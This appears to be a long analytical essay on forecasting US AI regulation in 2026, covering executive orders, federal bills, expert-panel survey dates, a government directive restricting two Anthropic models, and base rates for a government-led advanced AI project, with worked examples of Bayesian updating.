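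The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then cancelled it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the reversal to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instructs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

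Metaculus lists "Watered down EO reduces likelihood" among the key factors behind its forecast. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, also calls the order "scaled-back", but finds only two notable changes from the May draft. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials to consult. Lennett points out that the draft was voluntary too and contained the same disclaimer, so it would also have failed Metaculus' criteria. Forecasters should therefore have lowered their estimates when the draft leaked and revealed that the scheme was voluntary, and those who did had little reason to lower them again when the access period shrank.

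Some lawyers and commentators doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form", and thezvi argues in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* that it amounts to compulsory licensing because no leading developer could safely refuse. The same post quotes Sacks's reply that the order expressly forbids a licensing regime. The criteria favor Sacks's reading because they refer to requirements being "imposed". Metaculus forecasters were still at 21% eight weeks after the signing, so few of them can have thought the order had settled the question. But a forecaster should leave a small probability that whoever resolves the question will treat the scheme as mandatory.

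Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to test and report on their models. This shows that an executive order can impose such duties, but it is weak evidence of how likely Trump is to impose them, because he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Two events later in June pointed the other way: an export-control directive that restricted two Anthropic models, and a reported request that OpenAI stagger a model's release. Metaculus lists the request as raising the probability. The request showed that the administration was willing to intervene with a developer, but officials who can get what they want by asking have less need for an order, so the request's likelihood ratio may have been close to 1.

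In September the administration again chose a voluntary arrangement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that six companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests that turning the steps into law "over time" may make sense. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised cooperation with companies over regulation. The executive order issued the same day as the accord, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), rebrands AI across federal agencies, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026).

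In October, Trump announced a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The task force has since agreed deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December, the day the forecasting question closes. Because the pledges remain voluntary, the question could resolve as no even if all six companies meet that deadline.

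### Preemption and three bills

The route through Congress is tied to preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (State of AI, *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*). Trump responded in December 2025 with an order telling federal agencies to legally challenge state AI laws they consider onerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The order cannot cancel those laws itself, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

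LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that a new ban would realistically have to come with substantive federal AI policy. Outside the budget process, Republicans need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and those senators would want something in return. LawAI still thinks the most likely result is no deal.

If this is right, preemption and a federal safety law are strongly linked. In March, traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave preemption a 24% chance. Suppose a forecaster gives a federal safety law 10%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 2.4%. But if four in ten preemption laws would carry a qualifying safety requirement, the chance of both is 9.6%, and nearly all of the forecaster's 10% comes from this bargain. News that the bargain had collapsed should then lower both forecasts sharply.

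The bills have since moved away from that bargain. According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act two days after the June order. By late July the FRONTIER Act had a bill number, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Obernolte co-led its original version but has not formally joined Trahan's revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

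- **FRONTIER Act.** Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent organizations to verify developers' safety practices and sets no binding federal safety standards. If its evaluations are mandatory it would count on Metaculus. Whether it counts on Polymarket would depend on how the resolver treats the power to block a model.

- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced a licensing system under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It would count on both platforms.

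- **SAFE AI Act.** This is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and regulators could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most measures would start only after 18 months, but the question asks when a law is enacted, so the delay would probably not matter.

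None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Hashim and colleagues also expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which gives the bills' mostly Democratic sponsors a reason to wait for better terms. That lowers the probability of a federal requirement in 2026 but raises it for 2027.

### Two signals with one cause

A forecaster who started from 21% in late July had odds of 21 to 79, or 0.266. Suppose a senior official then announced that the president would sign an order requiring safety tests, and the next day a newspaper reported, citing unnamed staff, that such an order was being prepared. The news and all the likelihood ratios in this example are illustrative.

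The forecaster gives either signal alone a likelihood ratio of 4. The announcement raises the odds to 0.266 × 4 = 1.06, a probability of 52%. Applying the full ratio again for the newspaper report gives odds of 4.25, a probability of 81%.

That second step treats the report as if the announcement had never happened. Before the announcement, the forecaster might have expected such a report in 40% of the cases where a requirement was coming and 10% of the cases where it wasn't, which gives the ratio of 4. After an official announcement, newspapers would look for staff to confirm it whether or not a requirement was coming. The forecaster might then expect a report in 90% and 60% of those cases, a ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds from 1.06 to 1.59, a probability of 61%.

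| Treatment of the second signal | Its ratio | Combined ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 4 | 52% |
| Mostly repeats the first | 1.5 | 6 | 61% |
| Independent of the first | 4 | 16 | 81% |

Double counting adds 20 points here. If no requirement follows, it also raises the Brier score from 0.38 to 0.66.

September's news from Congress offered the same temptation in the other direction. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Three less hopeful articles followed on consecutive days. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action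 before the November elections "essentially shut". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, noted that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The three articles largely describe one fact, that Congress was not going to act before the elections. Counting that fact once, with a likelihood ratio of one half, lowers the probability from 21% to 12%. A forecaster who applied that ratio to each article separately would have lowered it to 3%.

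### How a forecast falls as its deadline nears

Even 12% may count some of that evidence twice, because a forecast with a deadline should fall when nothing happens. The simplest model assumes that enactment is equally likely on every remaining day. If a forecast is p and a fraction r of the time is left, the new forecast is

1 − (1 − p)^r

On 26 July, 158 days remained in the year. By 13 October half of those days had passed, and with no news a 21% forecast would have fallen to 1 − √0.79, or about 11%. A forecaster who had already made this adjustment should give little weight to an article whose main point is that no bill has passed.

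This decline is consistent with the rule that a forecast's expected change is zero. In July, the modelled chance of enactment by 13 October was 11.1%, which would have raised the forecast to 100%. The chance of no enactment by then was 88.9%, which would have lowered the forecast to 11.1%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 21%.

On 5 December, with 26 days left, the same calculation gives just under 4%. The real figure is probably lower, because the White House has repeatedly chosen voluntary measures and the three bills are still far from becoming law. However, the July forecast also included the chance that the resolver decides the June order already counts, and that part should not shrink with time. If it made up 3 of the original 21 points (again an illustrative figure), the model gives about 6% instead of 4%.

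A constant rate suits executive orders better than laws, because a president can sign an order on any day. Congress rarely passes much in the weeks before an election and often passes leftover measures just after one. A forecaster who expected a safety provision in a year-end package should have kept the probability fairly flat through October and cut it quickly once Congress left the provision out of the package.

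The time remaining also explains much of the gap between two forecasts for 2025. In late January, 25 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave 65%, with a range from 49% to 90%. The crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* finished at 1%, and no qualifying law passed. Under RAND's criteria, the forecasts have squared errors of 0.42 and 0.0001. But if the chance of a bill passing on any given day is constant, a 65% forecast in late January falls to about 8% by 6 December without any news, because less time remains.

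Time does not explain the whole difference. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd forecast was already 1% in mid-August, when the passage of time alone would have lowered the January forecast only to 35%. RAND's rules were also stricter. They required binding duties aimed specifically at AI, and the background note excluded the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Metaculus' title mentions only "a federal bill on AI regulation", which some forecasters may have read more broadly.

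Crowd forecasts still differed late in the year. On 1 November, 105 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2025) gave a 15% chance to a law that would very probably also have met RAND's criteria. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, Polymarket's question on a 2025 safety bill resolved as no.

The constant-rate formula also lets us compare forecasts with different deadlines. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks by January 2029, the figure used in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). At a constant rate, that is about 12% a year. The July 2026 forecast of 21% covered only five months, which corresponds to 42% a year. The earlier question also counted agency regulations, which should have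 made its forecast higher, so forecasters had become much more confident that a federal requirement would come soon.

### Lists of what would change a forecast

Some forecasters publish the events that would change their minds. An update condition is usable if it specifies an event others can observe, a deadline, and how much the forecast would change. Few of the published conditions for 2026 include all three.

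| Forecaster | Event | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated account on Manifold's second Metaculus copy | White House shelves its vetting study with no successor | September | from 45% towards 25% |
| Automated account on Manifold's Mythos question | An agency proposes mandatory testing of frontier models | "this summer" | none |
| thezvi | Any attempt to write the June scheme into law | none | none |
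| Metaculus' key factors | Watered-down order; staggered release | already past | direction only |

The account that had moved to 45% in May published the most complete condition, but the update it stated was too small. If the daily chance of a requirement being adopted is constant, 45% on 9 May falls to 26% by 1 September when nothing happens. A forecaster who also learned that the White House had dropped the most promising route should have gone well below 26%. The account's list of conditions also included the absence of any qualifying requirement by 31 December, which is the same as the question resolving as no.

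The condition also did not cover the actual outcome. It allowed for the study being shelved or replaced, but the study led to a signed order with voluntary testing. Someone following the list would not have known how to update on 2 June. An order with mandatory testing and an order with voluntary testing should have been separate events with separate probabilities.

The second account was trading on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, which requires a law or a final agency rule covering models with hacking or biological capabilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In June the account estimated a probability of 15–18%, while the market price was 35%. It would have changed its bet to yes after a formal proposal for mandatory testing or an emergency rule that skipped public comment, both of which are easy to observe. But raising its estimate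 above 50% would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 5, and the account didn't give a ratio for either event. It also didn't say how far its estimate should fall if the summer ended without a proposal.

Most of the questions listed in thezvi's post are about how the June scheme will work: which models it covers, whether the government holds them beyond 30 days, and whether tests extend to biological threats. These are sensible to watch, but only a few are relevant to whether a new legal requirement will appear in 2026.

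A forecaster at 21% in late July could have written a condition that also passes the consistency check: "If the House passes a bill with mandatory testing by 30 September, I will move to 50%; if it doesn't, to 16%." Suppose the forecaster gave a 10% chance to House passage, a 2% chance to a requirement already being in force by then, and an 88% chance to neither. These outcomes contribute 5, 2 and 14 points, which add up to 21. On 17 September, no AI bill from the summer's committees had yet reached the House floor, so that forecaster was on course to move to 16%.

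## A government restriction on an AI release: dates, scenarios and a near miss

The 2026 question about a federal safety requirement had a single deadline. Forecasters can also give probabilities for a series of dates, which shows both whether and when they expect an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of this kind from spring 2026, on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, a US government directive led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Anthropic had already released both models, so the directive didn't count as a restriction on initial release.

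### Reading the dates as conditional claims

The respondents belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys that record the full range of expert and public views on AI and the reasons behind them. The panel began with 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 in the AI industry, 76 computer scientists and 68 economists. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

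The ninth wave of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

Each pair of dates implies a conditional probability. The forecaster takes the chance that the event happens between the two dates and divides it by the chance that it has not happened by the earlier one:

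P(by 2030 | not by 2028) = (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 33%

P(by 2034 | not by 2030) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 50%

Someone who accepts the panel's dates and sees no restriction by 2028 should therefore lower the forecast for 2030 from 50% to 33%. The last period is four years long, which makes its 50% look like a sharper rise than it is. Converting each figure to a constant yearly rate makes the periods comparable. The rates depend on whether "by 2028" means by the start or the end of that year.

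| Period | Chance if nothing has happened before | Yearly rate if "by" means the end of the year | Yearly rate if "by" means the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to 2028 | 25% | 11% | 17% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 50% | 16% | 16% |

If the dates on the panel's three numbers refer to the end of each year, the panel expected governments to become noticeably more willing to act after 2028, but if they refer to the start, it expected almost no change in the yearly risk.

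Dates can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the panel's eighth wave, the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence is 2050. That date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave this an 80% chance. The unconditional probability of such a system by 2050 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. The institute attaches no such condition to the dates for a release restriction, so the 25% left over after 2034 covers both a later restriction and no restriction.

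### Why the medians may not fit together

The conditional figures above treat the panel's medians as if one person had stated all of them. In fact the institute takes the median separately for each date, so the middle answer for 2028 and the middle answer for 2030 may come from different people. Here are three imaginary experts, each with a consistent forecast:

| Expert | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2030 if not by 2028 |
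|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 56% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 7% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 17% |
| Median | 25% | 50% | 17% |

The medians for the two dates match LEAP's and seem to imply a conditional chance of 33%. But the median of the experts' own conditional chances is 17%, and none of the three experts gives a figure close to 33%. Averages don't have this problem. The experts average 25% for 2028 and 47% for 2030, which implies a conditional chance of 29%, and one person could hold all three estimates without contradiction.

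The best solution is to calculate the conditional probability for each respondent and then take the median. The institute did something similar elsewhere in the ninth wave, when it calculated the share of the total risk of global catastrophe that each expert attributed to AI and then took the median share. Without individual answers, a forecaster should treat the 33% as a rough guide.

### What early and late forecasters expected

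The experts who expected an early restriction thought AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. As evidence, they cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. They also named Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger, because its powers were due to take effect in August 2026. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only a restriction before the first public release would count for LEAP.

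Those who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes state action unnecessary. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology rather than its release.

People who expected a restriction could cite Anthropic's decision on Mythos as evidence that models had become dangerous, while people who doubted one could cite it as a sign that developers would hold such models back themselves. Their underlying disagreement was about what a government would do if a developer went ahead with a release that officials opposed.

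### The June directive

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It had unveiled them only days earlier (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

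The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The directive may have come very close to meeting LEAP's criteria. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that an official told Axios the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. If that account is right, officials wanted to stop the release in advance but relied on persuasion. If they had issued the same directive a week earlier, the question would probably have resolved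 as yes.

The restriction lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. The government revoked the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for security risks and fix them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that the company agreed to work with the government on future releases.

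### The OpenAI request and later events

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for the staggered release and that the first group would have 20 members. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Holmberg (2026) reports that by 8 July the company had scheduled the public release for the next day.

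This time the government intervened before the public release, so the timing met LEAP's criteria. Whether a request counts as a restriction is less clear. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's wider launch, but a White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". Still, OpenAI received the request while the government was keeping its main rival's models off the market, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

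When the institute explained why the June directive fell short, it referred to a directive that restricts a system's release. A request that the company could legally refuse probably does not meet that standard. The institute said it would monitor GPT-5.6, but it does not appear to have ruled on it publicly.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for reviewing models as a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This makes the LEAP question harder to resolve, because if officials block a release under unpublished terms, the public may see only a company announcing a delay.

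CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports one such announcement, on 30 November. Anthropic said it needed time to strengthen its protections against hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could go beyond January. The delay doesn't count because it was the company's own decision. It is an example of the voluntary restraint that late forecasters expected to replace state action.

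### How far a near miss should move the forecast

June's dramatic events should raise the forecast only modestly, because a restriction must meet three conditions to count. A government must want to hold back a model, act before the release, and use a binding order. The figures below split the outcome into nodes, each conditional on the ones above it. They are illustrative and cover the period to the end of 2028.

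| Node | Before June's events | After them |
|---|---|---|
| A government wants to hold back a model | 60% | 95% |
| It acts before the public release | 60% | 75% |
| It uses a binding order | 70% | 45% |
| All three | 25% | 32% |

The directive and the request both show that the US government is willing to intervene, so the first node's probability rises almost to 1. The second probability rises because officials approached OpenAI before its launch and because Anthropic has agreed to work with them on future releases. The third falls because a developer that has seen a rival lose two models overnight is more likely to agree to a mere request.

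A forecaster who updated only the first node would reach 40%. Updating all three gives 32%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Other forecasters may choose different numbers, but they should look for effects in both directions. The form of the two interventions also fits the late forecasters' arguments better than the early forecasters', because the government restricted Anthropic's models after their release and OpenAI agreed to wait.

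The two interventions should count as little more than one piece of evidence about the government's willingness to act, because the same administration carried them out within two weeks over the same concern about hacking. They are also weak evidence about the UK and the EU, whose officials took no part in either.

The forecast should then fall as time passes without a qualifying event. By 5 December 2026, about 81% of the time between the directive and the end of 2028 remained. If neither GPT-5.6 nor anything since has met the criteria, then at a constant event rate the 32% would have fallen to 27%, and the panel's original 25% to 21%. The 27% is close to the original 25% because the time without an event offsets most of the increase from the near miss.

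Uncertainty about the resolution matters more than either. If there is a 10% chance that the institute will decide GPT-5.6 counts, the forecast rises from 27% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.27 = 34%. A question about whether a government would cut off access to any advanced model, released or not, would already have resolved as yes. LEAP's dates are therefore a poor guide for people planning for government intervention in general.

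### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

Governments will have more reason to restrict releases if AI advances quickly. For several other questions in the ninth wave, the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

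One of these questions asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's forecasts were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything on this scale could happen. Their catastrophe forecasts already allow for government restrictions, so lowering them again because a restriction seems likely would count the effect of restrictions twice.

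To combine these forecasts into one, a forecaster needs a probability, or weight, for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* supplies weights from a separate survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The 69 economists surveyed gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would best match the moderate scenario and a 14% chance that it would best match the rapid one, which leaves 39% for the slow one. AI experts and superforecasters gave the slow scenario similar weights of 38% and 45% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

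If m is the chance of catastrophe under moderate progress, the law of total probability gives

P(catastrophe by 2030) = 0.39 × 0.08% + 0.47 × m + 0.14 × 1%

The published summary of the ninth wave doesn't include a figure for m, the middle forecast, but it should lie between the slow and rapid forecasts. The total is then between 0.21% and 0.64%, so it depends heavily on m. The rapid scenario contributes 0.14 percentage points, two-thirds of the lower total and about a fifth of the higher one.

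For a consistent forecaster, the panel's 50% chance of a release restriction by 2030 must also be an average over scenarios. For example, the chance might be 35% under slow progress, 55% under moderate progress and 75% under rapid progress, which average 50% with the economists' weights. If the forecaster changed the weights to 20%, 50% and 30%, more than doubling the probability of rapid progress, the forecast would rise only to 57%. A large change in beliefs about AI progress can have a small effect on a policy forecast when the chances under each scenario are this close together.

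There are good reasons to move the weights in that direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. In the survey's eighth wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that wave closed in May, a preview of Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

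### The scenario question that did not ask for probabilities

LEAP asked its own panel about the three scenarios in its first wave, in the summer of 2025. The answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and the institute first reported them as the chances of each scenario. In November 2025 critics pointed out that LEAP had instead asked respondents what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

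The share of votes an expert predicts for an outcome can be far from the probability the expert gives it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then predict a share of 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%. If another expert with the same opinion of the panel predicted 23%, that would imply a chance of rapid progress below 5%.

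Nobody knows how many respondents worked this out. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question, and others may have just stated their own probability. The average of 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and no later calculation can separate them.

The institute chose this wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote of the panel will produce a number against which to score each answer. It accepted the criticism of how it had reported the results and corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics suggested asking respondents for both their own probability and their prediction of the vote. Only a respondent's own probability can serve as a scenario weight, so the economists' 14% is a better starting point for rapid progress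 than LEAP's 23%.

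## A US government project to build advanced AI: forecasting from 35 past innovations

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to take two finished AI models offline. It could go further and build an advanced system itself, or direct companies to build one for it. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely this was. Their average answer was 34%, according to Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. The participants saw data on 35 past American innovations, close to half of which the government had led.

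### What counts as a government-led project

The workshop's target was "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new architectures. In an ideal test, some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, and others would work for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system. That test may never happen, so a panel of experts would decide from the available evidence whether a system qualified.

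A project is government-led if the federal government decides when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquires the finished model and can freely deploy its own copy. A project doesn't count if the White House can halt a company's training run but never receives the model. It also doesn't count if the government gets the model through a law that makes companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model, or buys AIR-10 from a company that has already finished it, because the government did not control the training.

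To answer the question, participants had to assume that AIR-10 would first be developed in the US by the end of 2035. The 34% therefore does not measure the chance that anyone will build such a system by then, or that China will build one first.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing one another's. The original Delphi method aims for a consensus, while IDEA averages whatever disagreement remains. The three-hour online workshop went as follows:

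1. **Investigate.** After a short training session in calibration, each participant privately entered a forecast and the reasons for it.
2. **Discuss.** The organizers revealed everyone's forecasts under pseudonyms and presented the historical data. A facilitator from the research organization RAND then led a discussion of the disagreements.
3. **Estimate.** Each participant gave a final forecast. They could also revise their numbers at any earlier point.
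4. **Aggregate.** The organizers took the plain average of the final forecasts.

Participants also gave a 90% interval around each probability. To do this, they had to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information and name a range that they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's probability. The average range was 11% to 61%.

### Thirty-five innovations in five classes

The organizers sorted the innovations into five reference classes, each sharing one feature with AIR-10, and left out technologies developed partly or wholly abroad.

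| Class | Members | Government-led | Smallest count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions with many uses across the economy | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Ambitious STEM technologies | Difficult goals that a serious field was trying to reach | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | 4 of 7 |
| Megaprojects | Projects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | 7 of 9 |
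| Historical AI developments | Much-cited American AI models | 23% | 3 of 13 |

The simple average of the five shares is 52%. But the smallest counts that fit the shares add up to 42 entries, and there are only 35 innovations, so at least seven entries must be repeats.

Some innovations, including the airplane, the computer and the internet, probably appear in both the general-purpose and STEM classes. Without the foreign inventions, the general-purpose list has five members: the airplane, mass production, the computer, the internet and biotechnology. The 40% fits if the government led two of them, the computer and the internet. The STEM class comes from *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving on when AI might match human abilities. Davidson's examples appear in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, and the eight that the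 organizers most likely kept are the atom bomb, nuclear power, the airplane, the Moon landing, the jumbo jet, the computer, the internet and the solar panel.

The atom bomb and the Moon landing almost certainly qualify as megaprojects too. The Apollo program alone cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973. The bomb is also an obvious candidate for the dual-use class, which would put it in three classes.

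A simple average gives each class a weight of one fifth, so each of the five general-purpose technologies gets 4% of the total weight and each of the eight STEM technologies gets 2.5%. An innovation in both classes gets 6.5%.

| Innovation | Likely number of classes | Weight in the 52% average |
|---|---|---|
| Atom bomb | 3 | 7.6% |
| Computer | 2 | 6.5% |
| Internet | 2 | 6.5% |
| Moon landing | 2 | 4.7% |
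| One historical AI model | 1 | 1.5% |

The atom bomb has about five times the weight of any past AI model, although the AI models are the cases most like AIR-10. Counting each innovation once lowers the base rate. Of the 42 entries, 21 (50%) are government-led. Removing the six repeats named above, five of which are government-led, leaves 16 of 36. Removing the seventh repeat, which is not identified, leaves 15 or 16 of 35, or 43% to 46%.

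The overlaps also make the results more sensitive to how a case is classified. According to the National Academies, the internet derives from ARPANET, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA created in the early 1970s, and from later programs at the National Science Foundation. Someone who thinks mainly of the commercial internet might call it a private development. If both the internet and the computer were classified as private, the simple average would fall from 52% to 39%.

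Even with repeats removed, the cases aren't independent. The five STEM technologies that the government most likely led (the bomb, nuclear power, the computer, the Moon landing and the internet) all date from between the Second World War and the early 1970s. War and the rivalry with the Soviet Union were common causes of many of them. One workshop participant noted that the government has led relatively few technology projects since the Cold War. The class is therefore good evidence for a government-led AI project only if competition with China comes to resemble that rivalry.

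The megaproject class has a different weakness. Projects of that size were mostly public because few companies could pay for them, but AI companies are already spending heavily to build AIR-10. Without this class, the simple average is 46%.

Davidson warned that his examples were chosen because they succeeded. This bias is serious for his question, how often ambitious research succeeds, but matters less here because the workshop's question assumes that someone builds AIR-10. It could still distort the result if famous government successes come to mind more easily than private ones.

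Participants could also set their own weights for the classes in an interactive tool that used linear regression. The tool estimated how much each feature, such as being dual-use, changed the chance of government leadership, then predicted that chance for a technology with AIR-10's features. With equal weights, the prediction was 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. A regression can count the atom bomb once, as a case with three features, instead of three times. But 35 cases are too few to determine reliably whether the bomb was a government project because it was expensive, difficult or dangerous.

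### Why the group settled at 34%

The group's forecast of 34% was well below these base rates. Moving from 52% to 34% takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.48, and moving from 45% takes 0.63. A forecaster who relied only on the AI class would start at 23% and need a ratio of 1.7 to move up to 34%.

The main argument for a government-led project was national security, which three participants cited. They thought the government would be more likely to step in if China seemed close to matching or overtaking American AI. One added that in 2024 a congressional commission on China had called for a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. Another pointed to the government's long record in high-risk technology.

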